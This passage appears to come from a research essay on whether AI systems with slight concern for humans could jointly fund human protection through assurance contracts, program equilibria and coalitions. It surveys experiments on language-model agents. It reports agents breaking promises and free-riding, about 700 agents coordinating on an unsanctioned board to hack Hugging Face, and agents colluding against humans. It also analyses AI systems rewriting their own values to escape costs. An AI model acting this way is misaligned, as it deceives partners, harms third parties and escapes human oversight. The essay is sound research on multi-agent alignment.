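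The organizer does not have to care about humans, because it could profit by charging each system just under 4 units and keeping almost all of the 302-unit surplus. However, Tabarrok expects competition between organizers to push the price down towards cost. The organizer also needs enough resources to make the bonus believable, since 99 bonuses would total 19.8 units, almost five times any one system's stake.

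In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok describes a donor who either pays $80 for a good worth $100 to him or, if the contract fails, collects a bonus. He concludes that this solves the public-goods problem. Forethought disagrees. If everyone must sign, the parties already had good reason to do so without the bonus, and one refusal still makes the contract fail. If fewer signatures are needed, parties are tempted to hold out because they hope the good will be funded anyway, and a bonus paid only on failure doesn't remove that temptation. Tabarrok's analysis of lower thresholds fits this objection. In his pure equilibria, exactly the required number sign, so the parties still have to settle who stays out.

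If Forethought's thousand agents sign independently, a bonus of ten cents raises the success rate from 33 to about 42 percent, and the organizer pays out about $52 in bonuses on average. With 100 million agents and a weight of 0.001 percent, the same bonus raises the rate from 0.1 to about 16 percent, but the average payout is $7.6 million.

An organizer can't recover this money by charging more. Tabarrok shows that the organizer's expected revenue, after bonuses, equals the value of the good to the least eager signatory, times the threshold, times the chance that the number of signatories exactly equals the threshold. Neither the price nor the bonus appears in this formula. He derived it for agents with private values, but it also holds for identical agents that sign at random. An organizer that had to break even could therefore reach a rate of at most about 33 percent in the first case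 and 0.1 percent in the second. A higher rate requires a sponsor, but none of the 100 million agents has more than $900 at stake.

Forethought makes a similar point about quadratic funding, which tops up donations from a matching fund. Without a government to collect taxes, it is unclear who would pay into the fund.

### Bonuses in the laboratory

Experiments with people are more encouraging. Tabarrok reported that every kind of refund bonus he tested raised the success rate of crowdfunding projects by about 20 percentage points, according to Foresight Institute's seminar summary, *Dominant Assurance Contracts*. Organizers paid the bonuses about a third of the time, although in theory they would never have to. The best version paid only early contributors. *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, also found this design effective. Early pledges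 bring a project closer to its target, so later contributors see sooner that their own money could complete it.

That mechanism is missing from Forethought's model, where everyone decides without knowing what the others have chosen. Pledges that accumulate in public give each party better information about whether its own pledge is pivotal, so one-shot models may be too pessimistic. But the laboratory experiments only included people who had already turned up to take part. A seminar audience member also worried that people might sign for the bonus without wanting the project, and Tabarrok agreed that this needed study. An AI system indifferent to humans could also sign just for the bonus whenever it expected a contract to fail.

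Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) presents the bonuses as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1954 that people will understate what a public good is worth to them. Yet bonuses help least when people's values are hidden. If each party's private value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the good costs nothing to produce, Tabarrok's profit-maximizing organizer asks for about half of the parties to sign, and the contract succeeds about half the time. He wrote that expected profit is then proportional to the number of parties, but *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, argues that it grows only with the square root of that number.

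The post's correction follows from Tabarrok's revenue formula. The organizer can expect to raise about 2 from 100 parties whose values total about 50, and about 200 from a million parties whose values total about 500,000. The share of total value it can raise therefore falls as the group grows. Mailath and Postlewaite found this weakness in voluntary bargaining generally, and a bonus does not remove it.

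The problem matters less if the organizer knows an amount that everyone would be willing to pay. For example, if each participant values the outcome at between 1 and 2, the organizer can charge each of them 0.999 and make the contract binding only if everyone signs. AI systems derived from one model might have stakes similar enough for this to work. The post's author suggests that advanced AI could make such contracts easier by predicting what agents value and by letting agents publish their code.

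### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, proved that many cleverer mechanisms cannot avoid all these troubles either. They observe that economists had designed several procedures that fund public goods efficiently, but had assumed that everybody takes part. In their model, as in Dixit and Olson's, each agent first decides whether to participate.

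In one example, two agents own 3 and 4 units. If both take part, they contribute 2 and 3, which produces 5 units of a public good. If the first agent stays out, it keeps its 2 units and still benefits from the 3 that the other contributes. Its welfare is 5.20 if it stays out and 4.22 if it takes part. The second agent also does better by staying out, at 6.08 compared with 5.83.

They also considered agents that care about both private consumption and a public good, under a standard procedure that charges each agent according to its benefit. The agent that would contribute least stays out if private consumption makes up more than half of its concern in a group of two, or more than about 0.16 percent in a group of a hundred. A system with slight concern for humans puts nearly all its weight on other goals, so it would exceed the threshold even in a group of two.

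Their most general result covers mechanisms for three or more agents that satisfy what they call contribution monotonicity, meaning that the total contribution of existing participants does not rise when a new agent joins. They proved that no feasible mechanism with this property gives everyone a reason to participate across a sufficiently wide range of circumstances.

Forethought cites the theorem but cautions that it covers only some one-shot mechanisms. It appears not to cover a unanimous assurance contract, because the total contribution of the first 99 systems jumps from 0 to 97 units when the hundredth signs, which breaks contribution monotonicity. The theorem also assumes that the parties know one another's preferences and that the good can be provided in any amount. For all-or-nothing goods, Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) note that participation games do have efficient equilibria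 in which no group of parties can gain by deviating together.

The theorem therefore matters more for how much land or energy humans would receive than for whether they survive. A contract could make even the amount all-or-nothing by offering only a fixed package. But if a party refused, humans would get nothing from the contract, whereas a weaker mechanism might have given them something.

### Minimum participation rules

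Treaties often use a version of this idea by coming into force only after a set number of countries have joined. Such a minimum participation rule can enlarge the coalitions in Barrett's simplest model, where a system gives up 1 unit to contribute and each of the hundred systems gains b. The following figures apply the rule to that model.

At b = 0.4, the stable coalition has three members if the agreement has no minimum size. If the agreement takes effect only with at least 90 members, any group of exactly 90 is stable, because each member nets 35 and would get nothing if it left. With a minimum of 100, each member nets 39. If the systems could choose the minimum before anyone knew who would stay out, and nobody made mistakes, they would all choose 100.

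If one system refuses, the other 99 would rather amend the rule and go ahead than get nothing, so a system that expects this will refuse. The same problem affects every high threshold described so far, including the unanimous contract to protect humans. If 99 systems have signed that contract and the last one holds back, each of the 99 would give up only about 0.01 units more under a new contract among themselves than under the old one.

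A threshold prevents free-riding only while the parties cannot or will not write a second contract. Software agents might be able to rule out writing one.

### Programs that read one another

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who submit computer programs to act for them, where each program can read the text of the others before it acts. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, where two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, they cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who changed ends up worse off, so neither wants to change.

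This conditional promise needs no court to enforce it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts as an older example of the same device, since each side's commitment depends on the other's. It also mentions shops that promise to match any competitor's price. If every shop does so, each one's best choice is to charge the monopoly price, and customers pay more. Conditional promises help the people who make them, but not necessarily everyone they affect.

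The hundred systems could each submit a program that contributes 0.98 units if all hundred programs have identical text and nothing otherwise. A system that submitted a different program would forfeit 3.02. The other 99 could not go ahead without it, because each system submits its program only once, and the programs then act. This rules out the second contract, at least if nobody can replace a program after reading the others.

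But Tennenholtz also proved that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium of this kind if each player gets at least as much as it could secure when all the others try to minimize its payoff. For the hundred systems, that minimum is zero, so any division of the 98 units can be an equilibrium as long as no system contributes more than 4.

| Program that all hundred submit | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer |
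|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays 0.98 | 3.02 | – |
| Everyone except system 1 pays 0.99 | 3.01 | 4 |
| Systems 1 to 25 pay 3.92 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Nobody pays | – | 0 |

Each row is an equilibrium, because a system that submitted a different program would get nothing. System 1 prefers the second row, system 2 prefers a version that exempts system 2, and so on. If each submitted its favourite, no two texts would match and humans would go unprotected. The programs can enforce a division of the cost, but the systems still have to agree on one. Equal shares are an obvious choice for identical systems, and the program could include a lottery. When stakes differ, no division is as obvious, so the systems have to bargain, which brings back the problems of attendance costs and hidden stakes.

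Requiring an exact match also makes Tennenholtz's equilibria fragile, since two programs that behave identically but differ by one character would not cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A program can instead simulate the other program to see what it does. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program for the prisoner's dilemma that occasionally cooperates unconditionally and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Without the occasional unconditional move, two such programs would simulate each other for ever. Oesterheld compares the result to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

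He extended the method to other two-player games. With a hundred players, a program that copies others also needs a rule for whom to copy when only some cooperate. A rule that lets the program cooperate after one refusal tolerates errors but also encourages free-riding. Under a stricter rule, a single refusal is enough to stop the program from cooperating, as it would be under a contract that requires unanimity.

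For AI systems built from neural networks, it may be easier to check that two systems' files match than to check how they will behave. Two copies of one model can confirm that their files are identical without understanding them. They would also have to compare their instructions, memories and anything else that influences what they do, since identical networks can act differently on different inputs. Each would also need proof that the file it had read was the one controlling the other system.

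### Changing one's values to escape the bill

Forethought thinks a deeper problem would remain even among perfectly rational agents that could read one another's preferences. A designer could offer a unanimous contract to exactly those agents that stood to gain, and all of them would accept. But an agent that foresees this can change its own values beforehand so that it no longer cares about the good. The designer then leaves it out because it would refuse to pay, and the others fund the good it used to care about.

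A system that erased its concern would pass any inspection of its values, unlike one that hides its concern in order to be paid. If one of the hundred systems did this, it would save 0.98 units and still gain the full 4, judged by the standards it held before the change. The other 99 would pay 0.99 each. Every system has the same incentive, and once fewer than 25 still cared, nobody would pay.

Forethought considers a countermeasure in which the designer commits in advance to offer the contract to everyone who had ever cared, and to cancel it if any of them refuses. A system that erased its concern would then destroy what it originally valued, so it would have no reason to erase it. The designer needs a reliable history of each system's values and must commit before the systems change themselves. The systems gain by changing before the designer commits, so the two sides are in what Forethought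 calls a commitment race.

The race favours the systems. If one has already changed, each of the other 99 would lose about 3 units if the threat were carried out, but only 0.01 more than under the original contract if the designer relented. A designer acting for them would therefore be strongly tempted to relent. If the designer and a system each committed without knowing of the other's move, the contract would collapse and humans would lose their protection because of a dispute over 0.98 units.

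Several replies are possible, though nobody has tested them on agents that can rewrite their values. Changing one's values to save a small amount is drastic, because a system that erased its concern for humans could no longer defend them in later disputes, as its earlier self would have wanted. It risks 4 units to save 0.98, so by its original standards the change is a mistake if it raises the chance that humans go unprotected by more than about 25 percentage points. When the saving is a much smaller fraction of the stake, even a slight increase in that chance is enough to deter the system.

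Copies of the same model have a further reason not to erase their concern for humans if they treat their own choices as evidence of what the other copies will choose. A copy that decides to erase its concern should then expect the others to do the same, leaving nobody to protect humans.

The parties could also fix their obligations early, before any of them knows how to change its values safely. If each deposits its share while it still values the protection, it saves nothing by changing its values later, because its payment depends on the values it held before. But at that stage the systems may also know least about how much protection will cost and which of them will survive to benefit from it.

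Mechanisms with several rounds might work better than any of the one-shot contracts, but researchers have studied them much less. Forethought spent less time on them and says one may work. Tabarrok left them to future research, but noted that the organizer would learn from a failed first round exactly which parties valued the good enough to sign. The organizer could use that list to design a better second offer. A party that foresaw this might refuse to sign at first to stay off the list.

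Paying in several rounds can both help and hurt. Suppose the hundred systems pay for protection in ten equal steps and stop if anyone misses a payment. No system risks more than 0.098 units on the next step. But by the last step only 9.8 units remain to be paid, and any three systems would gain by covering them, so a system that skips its final payment can be fairly sure that the others will pay the rest. Refundable deposits would avoid this, because all 98 units would stay at stake until the end.

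Repeated offers can also win over a party that has only postponed its answer, as in Okada's model, where in each round those who stay out get another chance to join. A system that has erased its concern won't respond to further offers unless it or someone else can undo the change.

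## How well today's AI agents organize themselves

The theories of coalitions and contracts described so far assume that parties know their own interests and calculate without mistakes. Today's AI agents don't fit that description, but researchers can observe how they behave in similar games. In these experiments, an agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that makes decisions in a task with other agents.

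An AI coalition acting for humans would need members that bargain with little effort, contribute to a shared good even when they could benefit without contributing, and keep to their agreement as the group grows. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents bargained readily, contributed only under some rules and prompts, and usually did worse in larger groups.

### Bargaining

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) mentions a competition in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. It also describes Project Deal, in which agents running on Anthropic's model Claude bought and sold real belongings on behalf of the company's employees, with no human taking part in the bargaining. The more capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones. In a coalition for humans, weaker systems might likewise end up paying most of the costs.

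Weaker models also made more outright mistakes. In the study's simulated supply chain, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, mid-tier models did so in 0.6 percent, and flagship models never did. A weak agent might therefore join a coalition on terms that leave it worse off, but humans couldn't count on strong agents to make the same mistake.

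*From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested leading models in simulated commerce and found that they usually reached deals but often missed trade-offs that would have created more value for both sides. Their strategic reasoning also fell short in markets with many competing agents.

Researchers brought the partners together in these experiments, so the results don't show whether agents would find one another or spend resources attending talks that might fail. An incident in July 2026 provides better evidence about finding partners. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined a common effort to hack the AI company Hugging Face. This shows that agents from one developer with a shared task can organize easily on a large scale,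 but it provides little evidence about agents with different goals or about how much effort agents would make on behalf of humans.

### Paying when free-riding is possible

In GovSim, a 2024 project, agents drew on a common resource, and the smaller models repeatedly used it up. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied the reverse problem, in which agents contribute to a common fund. Seven agents played 15 rounds, and each received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. Contributions grew by 60 percent before the group's members split them equally, so with all seven in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it gave.

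Before contributing, each agent chose between an institution without sanctions and one where members could reward or punish one another after seeing the contributions. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost the punisher 1 and took 3 from the punished agent. If everybody contributed everything and nobody punished, each agent would end a round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

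| Model | Average contribution | Chose the institution with sanctions | Free-rode | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The first two models are conventional language models, and the other three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. None of the four conventional models in the study free-rode, and Llama contributed slightly more than people had in the experiment that inspired this one. Reasoning models did worse on the whole, and o1-mini explained that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff.

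The results for o3-mini show how enforcement can use up the gains from cooperation. Its contributions should have raised the average payoff to about 47.5 tokens, but the agents ended up with 37, less than they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishments must account for the loss. However, this result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run.

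*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also casts doubt on whether agents can police one another. In a ten-round game with four players, the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered agents' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model. Some agents punished the most generous contributor in the first round, before anyone had provoked them. A coalition that relied on such agents to discipline defectors might drive away its best contributors.

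Some models put the group ahead of themselves. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), agents chose which city blocks to live on, and their choices affected both their own reward and the group's. Gemini-2.5-pro, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 quickly reached the best arrangement for the group, with or without a message board. Gemini accepted small losses to itself when the group gained more. Extended reasoning doesn't always lead to free-riding, since DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model.

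More recent models were much less generous in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models in four social dilemmas, games where everyone ends up worse off if they all follow self-interest than if they cooperate. Each game had two or three players and, in its basic form, a single round. The newer models nearly always defected, including those that didn't reason at length.

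Both studies tested GPT-4o. It never free-rode in the seven-agent game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, but did so about 80 percent of the time in the public-goods game of Tewolde and colleagues. The difference may come from the rules or the instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated the game, allowed rewards and didn't tell the agents what to aim for, while Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximize its own points.

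### Promises, contracts and mediators

Self-interested agents might still contribute if each could rely on the others, but public promises alone are a weak basis for that trust. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models announced what they would do and then chose privately. Leading models readily broke their promises when it served their own interests.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested promises that agents couldn't break. Two copies of a model had to cross a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the square's colour for each move. One started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. Reaching the goal earned 20 points, and each leftover chip earned 5.

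Without a contract, a player could promise a transfer to cover its partner's later moves and then refuse to make it. To form a contract, the players first negotiated for up to eight turns. In one version, software then made the promised transfers and gave a score of zero to any player that couldn't make them. In another, a separate language model read the negotiation and determined which moves the agreement covered. Wyse and colleagues found that such contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

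The agents performed poorly when one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. The independent player resembles an indifferent holdout, since it can do well without a deal. One contract, designed for this case, let the dependent player offer some of its finishing points in return for help.

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with mediators and other ways of supporting cooperation. A contract set payments between agents based on what each one did. A mediator was a program that played for every agent that delegated to it, and it could base its moves on how many had delegated. Each agent proposed a contract or a mediator, then the agents voted and played the game under the winning proposal. In other versions, the same agents met repeatedly, or agents met new partners and could see how those partners had behaved before.

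| Support for cooperation | Gain achieved when all six models are equally common | Gain achieved after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partners' own record only | 32% | – |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | Almost 100% |

The percentages are the share of the possible gain from full cooperation that the players achieved. Selection means a simulated process in which models that earn more become more common. It pushed out the more cooperative models when nothing supported cooperation, but favoured cooperation under contracts, mediators and repeated play. Competition therefore need not remove cooperative behaviour if the rules reward it.

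Tewolde and colleagues also proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under contracts, mediators, repeated play and the fuller version of reputation. In theory, all four could work equally well, so the large differences in the table reflect how the models behave. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because it is also an equilibrium for everybody to defect and reject any contract.

The agents had little trouble agreeing on a proposal. In most games, at least one proposal got every agent's vote 70 to 90 percent of the time, and the agents accepted the winning contract even more often. One good proposal was often enough, which suggests that a coalition acting for humans might need only one member who can write a sound contract.

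However, these games leave out the main temptation the hundred AI systems face, which is to stay out while the others go ahead. Three of the four games have only two players. In the public-goods game, a player who contributes gives up 1, and each of the three players gets 0.5. If one player stays out, the other two only break even by contributing, so that player can't expect them to go ahead without it.

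A contract that requires everyone's consent creates a different problem, because any agent can veto it. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), agents under a unanimity rule sensibly vetoed all 83 offers that would have harmed the party requesting a change, but they missed deals that would have helped everyone. The researchers ran 60 games twice, once with a reminder of the voting threshold and once with counts added to the reminder. In 26 games, the agents passed a mutually beneficial deal only with the counts, and in one game they did so only without them.

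The requesting party had asked for its preferred mutual gain in every game, so its silence can't explain the missed deals. Many of them went through when the researchers slightly changed how they presented the vote, which suggests that some failures that look like holding out are really due to confusion.

Across 18 games, the agents were also 41.7 percentage points less likely to harmfully exclude someone under unanimity than under majority rule. But unanimity protects only those who have a vote, and humans might not have one in a bargain among AI systems.

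### Larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents. Three models wrote strategies for repeated games, first in words and then as computer code. Some prompts asked the model to serve the group and others asked it to be selfish. During play, the agents couldn't communicate and saw only how many had cooperated in the previous round.

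The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the models and prompts that earned the most. The table shows how well groups did after many rounds of copying, on a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good that grows with each contribution | 65% | 4% |
| Disaster that half the group must pay to prevent | 57% | 23% |
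| Shared resource that overuse destroys | 91% | 15% |

Of the three, preventing the disaster is closest to the quorum of 25 systems that could protect humans. Under the game's payoffs, a group in which nobody ever contributed would score about 24 percent, so even after copying, the agents in groups of 64 did no better than if they had ignored the disaster.

In the public-goods game, agents in larger groups also had much less incentive to contribute. Each contribution doubled in value before the group shared it, so a contributor got back half of what it gave in a group of four but only about 3 percent in a group of 64. Contributors came out ahead only if more than half the group contributed, so the larger groups had to bring together 33 agents instead of 3, with no way to talk. This setup resembles spreading a fixed amount of concern for humans over more AI systems. It doesn't show how agents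 would behave if every new member had as large a stake as the others.

Even when all 64 agents used strategies that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had written to serve the group, they achieved only about half of what was possible in the shared-resource game. Large groups did well when they used strategies that the other two models had written for the same purpose.

Coordination would be part of the difficulty even if every agent wanted the same result. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) studied a guessing game in which players received feedback only on the group as a whole. Larger groups did worse, and the effect was often stronger for language models than for people. Some people kept the same guess throughout a game, which left fewer players who had to adjust. More people did this in larger groups, but none of the agents did it in groups of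 any size. The equivalent in a coalition would be members that settle on their share and keep to it while others adapt.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) also tested whether agents would stay in the groups they form. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, they ran 2,400 episodes with the older models GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3. The agents had different skills, and a group's value was based on its best member in each skill, minus a coordination cost that rose faster than group size. A set of groups counted as stable if no agent preferred to move to another group or be alone.

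With ordinary prompts, 41.8 percent of outcomes were stable. Asking the agents to reason step by step raised the figure to 58.4 percent, and a procedure for comparing coalitions raised it to 73.2 percent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the last two figures and gives the group sizes as 4, 8 and 16.

Stability depended largely on whether an agent gave the same answer when asked the same question again. Guo and colleagues derived a minimum chance of stability that falls with each close decision the agents must make. For example, if agents are consistent 95 percent of the time and their decisions are independent, the chance that they are consistent every time is 60 percent over ten close decisions and 8 percent over fifty. Larger groups that face more close decisions therefore have a weaker guarantee, though they may still be stable.

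Each agent's payoff depended only on the group it was in, so an agent could not free-ride on a group it had left. The 73.2 percent figure therefore measures how well agents sort themselves into teams. A coalition that protects humans could be much harder to keep together, because a member that leaves can free-ride on those that stay.

### When the shared good is human welfare

In all these games, the agents' payments benefit the agents themselves. No experiment found so far has several agents share the cost of helping humans or any other third party, although one may exist. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) comes closest. In it, single agents rated how willing they would be to help in six situations, on a seven-point scale. The more advanced models gave ratings close to people's, and models were generally less willing when helping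 was costly. But the agents had nothing to give up, and there was no other agent who could help instead.

In a direct test, researchers could give each agent its own task and a small reward for money that reaches a charity. They could vary the size of the reward and the number of agents, and let agents refuse to join. This would show whether agents with slight concern can organize, but not whether future systems would have that concern.

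Better cooperation among agents could make humans worse off. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents that ignore everyone else's interests may use mechanisms for cooperation to collude. A contract that helps AI systems fund human safety could also help them divide up resources that humans need.

### Prompts, training and more capable systems

Instructions strongly affect how much an agent contributes. In the public-goods game of Willis and colleagues, the strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote to serve the group contributed 67 percent of the time, and those it wrote to be selfish contributed 9 percent of the time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 68 and 8 percent. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found that agents stopped doing one another favours when their instructions told them to edit only what their own task required.

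An agent whose generosity depends on a line of text doesn't have a stake in the sense used for the hundred systems. A far more capable system might have lasting goals that no instruction could remove. It might also cooperate in a laboratory game because its training rewarded cooperation there, but act differently when real power was at stake. Training could also explain why newer models defect. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that even models that don't reason at length may now learn from the written reasoning of others.

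Findings about rules probably apply better to more capable systems than findings about generosity. Under the mechanisms that Tewolde and colleagues tested, agents mostly gave self-interested reasons for their choices, and a more capable system facing the same payoffs would have the same reasons to cooperate. But the contracts in these tests had automatic enforcement and at most three players. A hundred AI systems that cared slightly about humans would have to create the enforcement themselves.
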